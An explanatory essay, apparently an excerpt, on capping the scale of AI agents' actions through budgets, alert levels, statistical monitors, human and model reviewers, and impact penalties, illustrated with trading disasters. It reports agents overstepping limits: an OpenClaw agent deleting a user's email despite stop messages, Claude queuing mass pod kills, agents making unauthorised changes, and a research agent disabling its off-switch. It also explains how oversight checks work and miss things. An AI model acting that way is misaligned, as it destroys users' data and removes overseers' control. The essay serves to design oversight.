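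The level depends on a score from 0 to 1, which is the lowest of six measures. They cover whether the agents understand instructions as intended, change their behaviour when corrected, agree with the operator about the facts, have recently reported their state, and respond properly as a group. The remaining measure is the share of an irreversibility budget that the agents have left. As in Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's design, each action uses up some of the budget according to how hard it is to undo, but here people assign each tool a rating from 0 to 1 instead of estimating a loss in money. If *I* is the total rating of the actions so far and *B* is the budget, the measure is

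*remaining share* = 1 − *I* / *B*

The last column below shows how much of the budget an agent can use before it enters each level, if the other five measures are perfect.

| Score | Level | What the agent may do | Budget used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Normal | Carry on | Under 20% |
| 0.6–0.8 | Elevated | Carry on, with more checks | 20% |
| 0.4–0.6 | Restricted | Reversible actions only | 40% |
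| 0.2–0.4 | Minimal | Hold position; ask before each action | 60% |
| Below 0.2 | Safe state | Return to base, hold position or power down | 80% |

These settings are not fully consistent. An agent that has used 40% of its budget may take only reversible actions, so it can't use the other 60% unless the commander intervenes. The commander's dashboard gives a specific warning about the budget only when less than 30% is left, and by then the agent should already have dropped to the minimal level. Sahoo acknowledges that the measures need to be calibrated against real systems, and a company copying the idea would have to choose its own thresholds.

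Using the lowest measure instead of an average prevents five good readings from hiding one terrible one. But it also allows a single faulty or manipulated measure to restrict the whole group. Sahoo calls a deliberate attempt to do this "denial-of-governance", and suggests hiding the exact thresholds and varying them at random. Staff could still know what each level allows.

Sahoo illustrates the system with an imagined mission by eight surveillance drones. An enemy feeds them false sensor data after 23 minutes, and the score falls from 0.92 to 0.64. The commander tells them to ignore the supposed target, but one drone moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere. The score drops to 0.58, which limits all eight to reversible actions. The commander then resets that drone's beliefs about the target, and the mission is back to normal at 45 minutes with a score of 0.86.

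The story shows how the parts should work together but is not evidence that they would. At 33 minutes, the drones had 71% of their irreversibility budget left, so the score could not have reached 0.86 unless somebody had added to the budget. Sahoo lets commanders do this but doesn't mention anyone doing it here. A return to normal would be safer if someone had to approve it explicitly, as with DEFCON.

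As with spending limits, software outside the agent enforces the restrictions, by removing tools that the agent may no longer use.

### Levels for the refund fleet

Suppose the retailer keeps its daily budget of $120,000, but the warning at $90,000 also starts a stricter level, in which refunds above $20 need a person's approval. When the price feed fails, the agents' $50 refunds stop at $90,000, leaving $30,000 for customers who are owed small amounts.

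The new level would work less well if the agents responded by asking for $20 instead. Together, the 200 agents could then pay out $4,000 a minute and use up the budget in under eight minutes. Staff also couldn't review 200 requests a minute one by one. They would need a further level that stops all refunds, and the authority to declare it as soon as they saw what was happening.

It should be easier to tighten the limits than to loosen them. Any member of staff or the monitoring software could declare a stricter level, since a mistake would usually mean only a delay. A named manager should have to check the cause before lifting it. Hart and Goldwater similarly wanted to keep the job of deciding whether the country was under attack separate from the job of responding. For the retailer, this means the team that wants its refunds to go through shouldn't control the level.

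In a real product recall, the manager could declare a level that allows more refunds, but only for the affected product. This extra authority should expire at the end of the day, while a stricter level should stay in place until someone lifts it. Customers will complain about a forgotten restriction, but a forgotten permission may go unnoticed until the agents misuse it.

A company with several automated systems also has to stop them from setting off one another's alerts. When the refund fleet starts holding payments, customers complain. A support system might treat the complaints as an attack and restrict accounts, which would lead to more complaints. If each alert causes *r* further alerts on average, and *r* is below 1, a single false alarm leads to a total of

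1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1 / (1 − *r*)

alerts, including the original. That makes two if *r* is 0.5 and ten if it is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit.

Sahoo describes a similar failure among agents. When one agent behaves oddly, its neighbours become defensive and resist correction, which makes them look odd to the others. In Sahoo's design, an agent that notices strange behaviour reports it to the operator instead of becoming defensive. Company systems could follow the same rule and respond automatically only to what they measure themselves, such as payments or failed logins. An alert from another system would go to a person, who can ask what triggered it.

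## The case for review instead of a fixed number

Budgets, circuit breakers and alert levels all depend on thresholds that someone must set in advance. But a product recall can justify a total far above the threshold, while $110,000 of refunds on a quiet Tuesday probably means something is wrong, even though it is within the $120,000 daily budget. A reviewer can tell the two cases apart by checking what the refunds are for and what the fleet normally pays. The reviewer could be a person, a statistical monitor or another AI model.

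### Policies that score a sequence of steps

In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) propose judging each action by what the agent did before it. An agent may have good reasons to read a confidential database and to send an email. But if it emails someone outside the company just after reading the database, it may be leaking data, and a check that looked at each step alone would allow both.

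In their design, a "policy engine" outside the agent scores each step before it happens. Every policy is a function

π(*A*, *P*, *s*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

Here *A* is the agent and its registered purpose, *P* is the path (the list of steps it has taken so far on the task), *s* is the step it wants to take next, and Σ is a record that covers all the company's agents. The result is the probability that the step would break the policy. The engine then combines the policies into a single score, the probability that the step breaks at least one of them:

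*v* = 1 − (1 − π₁) × (1 − π₂) × … × (1 − πₙ)

If one policy gives 0.3 and another gives 0.5, the combined score is 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. Depending on the score, the engine can allow the step, end the task or ask a person. A whitelist is a special case in which the policy doesn't use the path or the shared record and returns 0 for permitted actions and 1 for all others.

One of their example policies addresses scale with a score that rises steadily with the number of steps and reaches 1 at a set maximum. With a maximum of 1,000 steps, the accounting agent would have scored 0.5 after about two minutes and 1 after about four, having spent roughly $3,000. But someone still has to choose the maximum, and the policy covers only one agent's path. Like a session limit, it would miss a refund agent that starts over with each customer. To catch the faulty price feed, the retailer would need a policy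 that uses the shared record, for example to add up all the refunds based on the same feed.

The combined score can also grow artificially with the number of policies, though Kaptein and his co-authors write that it does not. The formula treats the policies as independent, so if five of them each give 0.2 because of the same odd detail, the score is 0.67. The proposal is conceptual and has no experiments, and Kaptein and his co-authors list the calibration of such scores as an open problem.

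### The cumulative-sum test

Statisticians have a simpler way to judge a pattern against its history. A control chart, which factories use to monitor production, raises an alarm when a single measurement is more than three standard deviations (a measure of how widely values normally vary) from the usual average. This works well for big jumps but is slow to detect a small, lasting change. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, detects such changes by adding up the small excesses until the total is large enough to raise an alarm.

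Let *x* be the latest measurement, μ the usual average and σ the standard deviation. The test first converts the measurement into standard deviations and then updates a running score *C*:

*y* = (*x* − μ) / σ

*C* = max(0, *previous C* + *y* − *k*)

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart raises an alarm when its running total *C* exceeds a threshold *h*. The allowance *k* stops ordinary variation from accumulating. Because *C* can't fall below zero, the agents can't build up credit in a quiet month to use later. Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control* that the best *k* is half the change one wants to detect, so *k* is 0.5 for a change of one standard deviation.

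*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an example with an average of 50, a standard deviation of 5 and *h* = 5. After seven measurements, the average rises to about 56.5. The eighth measurement is 59.8, which raises *C* from 0.14 to 1.59. The next four raise it to 2.99, 4.35, 4.98 and 5.91, so *C* passes *h* and triggers the alarm at the fifth measurement after the change. The ordinary chart would give no alarm, because it needs a value above 65 and the highest of the 15 measurements is 60.7.

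The table gives the average number of measurements before an alarm.

| Change in the average | Three-sigma limit on each measurement | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 155 | 38 |
| 1 standard deviation | 44 | 10 |
| 2 standard deviations | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 standard deviations | 2.0 | 2.6 |

Suppose the retailer's daily refunds average $80,000 with a standard deviation of $8,000, and a fault adds $8,000 of mistaken refunds each day. On average, CUSUM would detect the fault after about 10 days, at a cost of $83,000. The three-sigma limit would take about 44 days and cost $351,000. The $120,000 budget would almost never trigger, because it is four standard deviations above even the new average.

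The three-sigma limit detects large jumps slightly faster than a CUSUM does, so factories often use both. A CUSUM on daily totals would be far too slow to catch the faulty price feed.

A variation of the test also helps when a process restarts after a repair. If *C* starts at half of *h* instead of zero, the test detects a one-sigma change after 6.4 measurements instead of 10.4, and false alarms become only slightly more frequent. The retailer could use this when it restarts its agents and isn't sure it has fixed the feed.

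These figures assume that the retailer knows the usual average and that one day's refunds don't affect the next day's. Real refunds rise after Christmas and vary by weekday, so the retailer would have to compare each day with a forecast for that day. An alarm means only that refunds have risen, so somebody still has to find out whether customers are owed the money.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

People don't always look carefully when a system asks them to. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London business wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator, the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth more than $7,000, so the system created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

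The trader did check the size, but a data feed was down and the system had replaced the missing price with −1. The field the trader looked at therefore showed −58,000,000, which seemed right.

At 8:56 a.m. a box appeared with 711 warnings. The trader could see only the first 18 without scrolling. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), from the regulator responsible for the soundness of banks, explains that the box mixed two kinds of control. A hard block stops an order, and the trader can't override it. A soft block is a warning the trader can dismiss. Sixty-five of the 711 were hard blocks, and they stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion. The trader dismissed the other 646 with one click.

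The basket had also exceeded a soft limit of $100 million on its total value, but the warning didn't show the total because of the missing data. A second box then showed a total of about $196 billion for the remaining 291 orders, and the trader clicked "OK".

Later controls blocked or suspended most of these orders, but Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest at 9:10. An index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of about £62 million.

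The hard limit on each order was $2 billion, and the 291 orders that got past it averaged less than $700 million. Citigroup's New York desk had a hard limit of $4 billion on the whole basket, but the London desk had none. A $4 billion limit would have stopped the mistake, even though it was nearly 70 times the size of the intended trade. Even a very crude fixed limit can therefore catch the worst errors, as long as it applies to the total and nobody can override it.

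The people responsible for monitoring the trading did no better. One team was on leave, and the team covering for it escalated none of the 284 alerts it received about large orders, while its staff phoned other desks and read the news to find out why the market had fallen. Another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and that team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket.

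The trader found the mistake after opening a risk report at 9:07, expecting to see that the desk had bet about $1.1 billion on rising share prices. Instead, the report showed an $800 million bet on falling prices, which was growing quickly. The trader had clicked past a much larger number 11 minutes earlier, but this time had a specific figure in mind to compare with the screen.

### Approval fatigue

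Users of AI agents also approve nearly everything. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, traditionally asked for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August, they accepted 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

That could mean that nearly all the requests were harmless, so Anthropic ran an experiment. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

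The testers were not working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than usual, but they also knew that someone was evaluating them. Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it wanted to replace these requests with an automatic check. Still, 13.6% is very far from anything a company would call a safeguard.

Many users also turn off approval requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them, and 62% of users have used that mode or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

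A repeated fault gives reviewers many chances to notice it. If a reviewer has a 5% chance of spotting each mistaken refund, it takes 20 refunds on average to catch one. At $50 each, the loss is only $1,000, provided the reviewer can stop the whole fleet, not just the one refund. This assumes that a careful reviewer could see that each refund is wrong. If the faulty feed has also changed the price on the reviewer's screen, every mistaken refund will look reasonable.

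### AI models as reviewers

In the same experiment, Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six that the check had allowed, so using both would have stopped 943.

The check works in two stages. First, a model makes a quick yes-or-no decision and errs on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, it considers the action again, this time reasoning before it decides. The model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's own explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to go back to a person.

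In Anthropic's earlier tests, the second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% of harmless actions to 0.4%. At that rate, the retailer's staff would have to review about 16 of its 4,000 refunds on a normal day. But the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated an earlier remark as permission. For example, a user had asked the agent to tidy up some work but had not agreed to everything the agent then did as part of the tidying.

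Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test on deliberately ambiguous requests, in which auto mode's check missed most of the risky actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

A model can detect an abnormal scale if it is shown the whole effect at once. Inside Anthropic, Claude once tried to kill processes on about 2,000 pods (small groups of programs on a shared cluster) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. The check flagged the commands before they ran. The refund fleet would be much harder to check, because a model reviewing one agent's conversation at a time would be shown only a customer, a price difference and a $50 refund. It would also need the fleet's total, and preferably the usual total for comparison.

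### Summer Yue's inbox

An instruction to ask first does not help if the agent loses it. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on a computer in her home. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she agreed. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that this had worked for weeks on a test inbox.

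Yue's real inbox was far bigger. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, she explained that its size had triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier part of a conversation to make room for more. Compaction removed her instruction, and the agent began deleting. She messaged it from her phone to stop, but it carried on, and she had to run to the computer to stop it.

Accounts of the damage differ. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) says hundreds of emails were deleted, Goldman reports that Yue lost her entire inbox, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) mentions only an attempt to delete. Yue wasn't sure of the full cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had already removed all the instructions to be proactive that she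 could find.

If Yue's explanation is right, the size of the job removed the safeguard against doing too much. Testing on the small inbox could not have revealed this, because it never triggered compaction. Her weeks of testing may have made things worse by giving her confidence in the agent. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* describes this as automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has been reliable.

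Yue's rule was only text in the agent's conversation. Kaptein and colleagues point out that such text makes bad actions less likely but can't prevent them. If the email service had held every deletion until she confirmed it, losing her instruction would have done no harm. A limit such as 20 deletions without approval would also have worked, but it would have to count emails rather than commands, because one command in her screenshot was meant to trash every email older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of emails to keep.

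### Official guidance on when to ask

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, suggests that agents should need approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour. Users may also want to set their own limits, such as a maximum price for purchases.

IMDA's example of unusual behaviour is an agent that picks a delivery route twice as long as the median, which compares the route with past routes rather than a fixed distance. But IMDA also counts payments among the irreversible actions. If the retailer followed that literally, its staff would have to approve all 4,000 refunds a day, which at 30 seconds each would take 33 hours of work. IMDA recognises that continuous human oversight of every workflow is impractical at scale.

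It also recommends checking the reviewers. Reviewers who almost never refuse anything, or who answer very quickly, may be approving actions without reading them. The system should refuse an action if nobody is available to approve it.

American guidance for brokers is less definite. FINRA, the industry body that oversees them, warned in its 2026 oversight report about agents "acting autonomously without human validation and approval". The report also describes keeping logs of prompts and outputs and having people regularly check for errors, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). Ruppert, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, repeats the warning about autonomy in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a later article on how firms use agents. He gives no amount above which an agent must ask for approval, and he says the article creates no new requirements, though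 existing rules still apply to firms that use AI.

### Fewer requests with more information

People may review better if the system asks them less often and about larger decisions. Claude Code users refuse only 3% of requests for single actions, but they reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before starting work. This suggests that people read the plans, but it doesn't prove that they catch more dangers this way, because some of the rejected plans probably just weren't what the user had in mind.

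The natural time for the refund agents to ask for approval is when they reach their budget. A poor request would read "Approve refund of $50?", and the manager would see it 200 times a minute. A better one would show the manager that the agents propose to pay another $60,000 to 1,200 customers and have already paid $120,000 today, compared with the usual $80,000. It would also show that nearly all the new refunds are for exactly $50 and depend on one price feed, which the manager could then check.

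Showing the total isn't enough, as Citigroup's second box demonstrated. IMDA suggests requiring the reviewer to write a justification for risky actions. The system could also make the reviewer enter the expected total before showing the real one. If Citigroup's trader had typed in $58 million, software could have compared it with $196 billion and blocked the trade.

The approval should cover only what the manager has seen. IMDA describes how Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, does this for its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human-resources director signs an authorisation that lists the employee records the agent may use and limits the total bank transfer to the base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against the authorisation and blocks anything it doesn't allow. The limit is a fixed number, but someone who knows what the payment is for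 sets it again each month.

Broader approvals are riskier. In CodeBuddy, Tencent's programming agent, permission to edit files ends with the session, but permission to run a shell command can last for the whole project. The agent can then run that command any number of times, although it asks for approval again if a later version of the command looks suspicious.

The retailer's manager should therefore approve a list of 1,200 refunds with a maximum total of $60,000, rather than "more refunds today". The permission should expire that evening, and the system should recheck the total before paying. The retailer could also occasionally send the manager a fake request containing an obvious mistake, as Anthropic did with its testers, to check whether the manager still reads the requests.

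## Can the size of an effect be measured in advance?

A budget can only limit what its owner can count before an action takes effect. Refunds are easy to count in dollars, but signing contracts, editing databases and sending emails are much harder to budget for. Anyone who doubts that a company can put sensible numbers on such actions has good reason to prefer a circuit breaker or a reviewer.

### Five measures of one purchase

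In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation, an agent makes a $20,000 purchase. If the agent bought the goods for a customer who had agreed to pay the same amount for them, the company could measure the purchase's size in at least five ways.

| Measure | Amount counted | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actions | 1 | The size of each action |
| Face value | $20,000 | How much the company could recover |
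| Net exposure | $0 | The chance that the customer doesn't pay |
| Worst case | $20,000 or more | How unlikely the worst case is |
| Residual loss, at 95% confidence | $10,400 | How bad the other 5% of cases are |

The choice greatly affects how much the agents can do. A budget of $250,000 allows 12 such purchases if each is counted at face value and 24 if each is counted at the residual loss. Face value can also be far too low, as when an agent rents a server for $5 and publishes the company's customer records on it.

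A budget based on worst cases would block nearly everything, because almost every action has a terrible worst case. Even a routine email could start a lawsuit. Such a budget does have the advantage that nobody has to estimate a probability.

Whatever the company counts, the limit shouldn't rise with the agents' own activity. In the flash crash, one program's selling limit was set at 9% of trading volume, so the limit rose as the program's own sales added to that volume.

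### Value-at-risk and expected shortfall

Residual loss is uncertain, so each action's value-at-risk counts against the irreversibility budget. Value-at-risk is the smallest amount that the loss has, for example, a 95% chance of staying within. An alternative is expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases.

Suppose an action has a 4% chance of losing $100 and otherwise loses nothing. The loss is zero in 96% of cases, so the value-at-risk at 95% confidence is $0. The worst 5% of cases consist of the 4% with a loss and another 1% without one, so the expected shortfall is

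(4% × $100 + 1% × $0) / 5% = $80

Now suppose an agent takes two such actions and the losses are independent. The chance that neither loses money is 0.96 × 0.96 = 92.16%, so the chance of at least one loss is 7.84%. That is more than 5%, so the value-at-risk of the pair is $100. A budget that added the two separate values would record $0 for the pair.

Both actions lose money in 0.16% of cases. The worst 5% therefore consist of that 0.16% and another 4.84% in which one action loses money, so the expected shortfall of the pair is

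(0.16% × $200 + 4.84% × $100) / 5% = $103.20

The separate expected shortfalls add up to $160, which is too high but safe, because the sum is never below the expected shortfall of the whole, even if the losses are connected. Value-at-risk lacks this guarantee, so the separate values can add up to less than the value-at-risk of the whole.

The problem grows with the fleet. If 200 agents each take one of these actions, a budget based on value-at-risk totals $0, although the fleet will lose $800 on average and, if the losses are independent, is almost certain to lose something. If all 200 actions depend on the same price feed and therefore lose money together or not at all, there is a 4% chance of losing $20,000. The value-at-risk is then $0 even for the fleet as a whole, while the expected shortfall is $16,000, the sum of the 200 individual expected shortfalls.

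Adding up expected shortfalls therefore works well for a shared fault, which is the retailer's main worry. If mistakes are independent, however, $16,000 would be 20 times the average loss, and the budget would block a lot of harmless work.

Value-at-risk is a reasonable charge for purchases, because cancelling one usually costs something. But the charge for a command that wipes a disk one time in fifty would be zero at 95% confidence. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler consider setting cautious charges that account for connected losses an open problem. In their simulation, charges that were too low often pushed losses over the tolerance.

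Expected shortfall is hard to estimate because it depends on how bad the worst cases are, and the company may have seen very few of them. The company also can't simply recalculate the figure before every action, because the results may conflict over time, according to *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026). A plan can look acceptable in the morning and unacceptable at noon, whatever happens in between.

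### Net exposure at Société Générale

Gross exposure is the sum of all positions, and net exposure subtracts the ones that offset each other. If a bank has bought €100 million of futures on a share index and sold €95 million of the same futures, its gross exposure is €195 million and its net exposure is €5 million. Net exposure is the better measure of how much the bank will lose if the index moves, provided that both sets of trades are real.

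Jérôme Kerviel's trading desk at the French bank Société Générale had a €125 million limit on its net position. According to *Mission Green* (2008), the bank's internal inspection report, his manager checked that limit properly. But Kerviel hid his real trades by entering fictitious ones in the opposite direction. The inspectors found 947 of these. He often gave them a start date far in the future, because nobody would try to confirm such a trade until a few days before it began. By then he had cancelled it and entered another.

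In October 2007, the bank's risk staff reported that the desk was €10 million over its limit because of overnight positions in three shares. By the end of the month, Kerviel's hidden position had reached €30 billion. He closed it in November, then bought €49 billion of index futures, nearly 400 times the desk's limit, in the first weeks of January 2008. The bank discovered the position on 20 January and sold it over three days, losing €6.4 billion. His hidden profits from 2007 reduced the overall loss to €4.9 billion.

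The bank had no check on very large gross positions, or on trades that someone later cancelled or changed. Its internal monitors did raise alarms 93 times, according to FX Markets' *Kerviel acted alone*, but staff were too ready to accept Kerviel's explanations. His fictitious trades could hide his position but not the movement of real money, which provided some of the best evidence. His main account had paid €6.2 million in brokerage fees in 2007, and it held an unexplained €1.3 billion of extra cash around the new year.

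Net exposure can understate risk even without fraud. Knight Capital's unwanted purchases and short sales nearly cancelled out, leaving a net exposure of about $350 million. But they were in different shares, so Knight could lose money on both at once.

The retailer could make the same mistake if it subtracted the value of returned goods from its refunds. An agent that recorded a $50 return with every $50 refund would keep the net total at zero, even if no parcels arrived. The retailer should count each refund in full until the warehouse has the goods, and should also limit gross refunds.

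### A new risk model at JPMorgan

In 2012, JPMorgan Chase's London investment office lost about $6 billion on derivatives. Mother Jones' *I Can’t Keep This Going* reports that the office broke its risk limits 330 times in the first four months of that year. The bank responded by changing how it measured risk. According to the US Senate's investigation, a new value-at-risk model roughly halved the reported risk, although the office had not made its positions any safer.

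The Senate and the bank explained this differently. The Hill's *Senate report rips JPMorgan for skirting rules, disguising losses* says the Senate report described traders who pushed for a new model when they should have changed their trades. GlobalCapital's *VaR Model Errors Masked Derivatives Losses, Says JPMorgan* reports that the bank's task force blamed operational errors in the model. Both explanations could be true, since traders may welcome a faulty model that gives them more room to trade.

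The office also changed how it valued its losses. A bank spreadsheet from March showed the year's losses as $161 million under the new method and $593 million under the old one. On 10 April, the office estimated that day's loss at $6 million. Ninety minutes later, it raised the estimate to $400 million.

Circuit breakers have this problem too, because they rely on someone measuring the damage. A rule that halted trading after $500 million of losses would have triggered under the old method but not the new.

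A company that changes how it counts its agents' actions against a budget should compare the old and new methods on the same past actions. If the new method counts each action at half the old amount, an unchanged budget will allow twice as much activity.

### Deleted data, outages and disclosure

Many of the worst things an agent can do can't be measured in money. The company could count the records deleted, the minutes of an outage or the people who saw disclosed information, but these counts leave out much of what determines the harm. Deleting a thousand records that have a backup may matter less than deleting one that doesn't, and one leaked trade secret may do more harm than ten thousand leaked email addresses.

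A company can sort actions by how well it can undo them. *Revisable by Design* (2026) uses four classes. Actions in the first class change nothing. Those in the second can be reversed exactly, usually with little effort. Those in the third can only be compensated for, with some loss the company can't avoid, and those in the fourth can't even be compensated for. Once the agent has acted, a better model or prompt can't reduce the effort or the loss.

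*Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts actions into five classes by how hard they are to undo. By default, its software asks a person before any action in the hardest three. The paper also gives examples of reversals that only seem complete. An agent can delete a public message, but people may already have read it. It can restore an old version of a file, but this may erase a colleague's later work.

Classifying actions by reversibility doesn't measure their scale. Changing one file and changing a million files are both reversible if the company has copies, but restoring a million could take days. *Can You Undo It?* therefore treats reversibility as an addition to severity limits, not a replacement for them.

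### Impact measures in AI safety

AI safety researchers have tried to find a measure that would cover every kind of side effect without requiring a list of harms. Much of the early work used small simulated worlds, in which an agent gets a reward for doing its task and a penalty for changing anything else.

An early idea was to penalise the agent if it could no longer return to the starting state. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, pointed out that such an agent gets the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. They proposed relative reachability, which averages the loss over all the states the world could be in:

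*penalty* = (1 / *N*) × Σ max(*R*(*s′*, *x*) − *R*(*s*, *x*), 0)

Here *s* is the current state, *s′* is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing, and *N* is the number of possible states. *R*(*s*, *x*) is how easily the agent can get from state *s* to state *x*, where *x* stands for each possible state in turn.

Suppose the agent can break vases but not repair them, and *R* is 1 for any state it can reach and 0 otherwise. With three vases, there are eight combinations of broken and intact. Breaking one vase puts four of these out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5, and breaking all three puts seven out of reach, for a penalty of 0.875. With a hundred vases, breaking the first still adds 0.5 to the penalty, and breaking the other 99 adds just under 0.5 in total. The penalty grows with scale, but it gives an agent that has broken ten vases almost no reason to spare the rest.

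The measured size of an effect also depends on what the world is compared with. If the penalty compares it with its starting state, the agent may take away a customer's sushi to stop them eating it, because that is irreversible. If the penalty compares it with a world in which the agent never acted, the agent may rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect its reward and then put the vase back to be smashed, as it would have been without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that moment, and look ahead to catch delayed effects.

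Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measure how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve other goals. If *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is how well the agent could achieve goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ means doing nothing, then

*penalty*(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

*adjusted reward* = *reward* − λ × *penalty* / *scale*

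The scale is usually the sum of the values *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅), and λ sets how cautious the agent is. Suppose there are two other goals, and the agent could score 10 on each if it did nothing. An action that changes these scores to 6 and 13 has a penalty of 4 + 3 = 7. Dividing by the scale of 20 gives 0.35, and with λ at 0.67 the agent's reward falls by about 0.23.

The formula penalises gains as well as losses, so the agent has less reason to gain power or avoid being switched off. In the experiments, five random goals were enough to stop the agent from pushing a crate into a corner where the crate would get stuck. But the basic version still disabled its off-switch, because the shutdown would have come a step later and so barely affected the penalty. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that the method also works in complex environments.

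A penalty of this kind discourages large effects but does not cap them. If each refund is worth more to an agent than the penalty for issuing it, the agent will keep issuing refunds. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the method to language models. It replaces the other goals with scores from several overseers and raises λ whenever something goes wrong.

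Other recent work tests the simpler question of whether an agent changed anything it had no permission to change. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 language models 201 office tasks involving emails, calendars and support tickets. The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. In *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), programming agents completed more than 95% of tasks chosen to test for harm, but only 37% without causing harm.

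Such tests are easier to score than general impact measures because they don't rate severity. A run in which the agent comments on the wrong ticket counts the same as one in which it cancels a whole series of meetings. Counting bad runs is enough to compare models, but it doesn't give a company a number to put in a budget.

### Pricing each action

Insurers have long priced rare and varied losses, so some researchers have applied their methods to agents. *Insuring Every Action* (Hao-Hsuan Chen, 2026) proposes setting aside a reserve for each action before it happens. The software sorts actions into seven classes, from reading data to making commitments to outsiders. If the reserve for a risky action exceeds the remaining budget, the agent has to do something safer, such as drafting a refund for a person to approve.

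The design also fixes the problem with adding up value-at-risk. If the company wants to be 95% sure that total losses stay within total reserves, it divides the remaining 5% among all the actions. With two actions, each reserve must cover its action's loss in 97.5% of cases. An action with a 4% chance of losing $100 then needs a reserve of $100, where the earlier calculation gave $0. This works even if the losses are connected, as long as each reserve is calculated in light of what has already happened.

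But the required confidence in each reserve rises with the number of actions. For 200 actions, each reserve must fall short no more than once in 4,000 cases. Few companies will have seen an action go wrong often enough to estimate a reserve that reliable.

Chen tested the idea on database agents, including some that wrongly believed a table was unused. Three models each made five attempts at two tasks. With a budget of 500 units, the system prevented all the losses. With 6,500 units, enough to cover the reserve for deleting the table, two of the models deleted it every time and the third did so in two of five attempts. The budget therefore either blocked a single very harmful action or allowed it.

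Splitting was a problem at first. A $500 refund needed a reserve of 675 units, but ten $50 coupons needed none, because each was small enough to pass automatically. Chen fixed this by adding up the payments to each customer and calculating the reserve from their total *E*:

*reserve* = 1.5 × max(*E* − 50, 0)

The ten coupons then also need 675 units. But the mistaken refunds from the faulty price feed could still get through. If each of the 12,000 in the first hour went to a different customer, every total would be $50 and every reserve would be zero.

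Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, propose a standard for protecting an agent's customers. The customer's fee stays in a separate account until the agent has done the job. If the agent also handles the customer's money, an insurer can cover the risk for a premium and ask the agent's provider for a deposit. In their simulation, the insurer estimates the chance of failure as

*estimate* = *p* × (1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*) × *f*

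where *p* is the true chance, *m* is the share of bad transactions the insurer misses, and *f* is the share of good ones it wrongly flags.

Suppose *p* is 2%, *m* is 10% and *f* is 5%. The estimate is then 6.7%, more than three times the true chance, because failures are so rare that even a fairly good detector flags mostly harmless transactions. On a $10,000 job, before any deposit, the insurer would expect to lose $670 when the real average is $200, and could set its price much too high.

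The simulation doesn't use real failure rates, and Hua and colleagues leave the choice of loss model to whoever adopts the standard. Their loss model also covers only financial losses. Insurers may provide better data. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests multiplying severity, probability and exposure, with some adjustments, and estimating probability roughly from performance tests. But *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) notes that cyber insurers have already faced scarce incident data and connected losses.

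### One scale or several limits

If a company could convert every effect into dollars, it could have one budget for everything. Its agents could use the budget wherever it was most valuable, and nobody would need to guess how much of each activity they would have to do that day.

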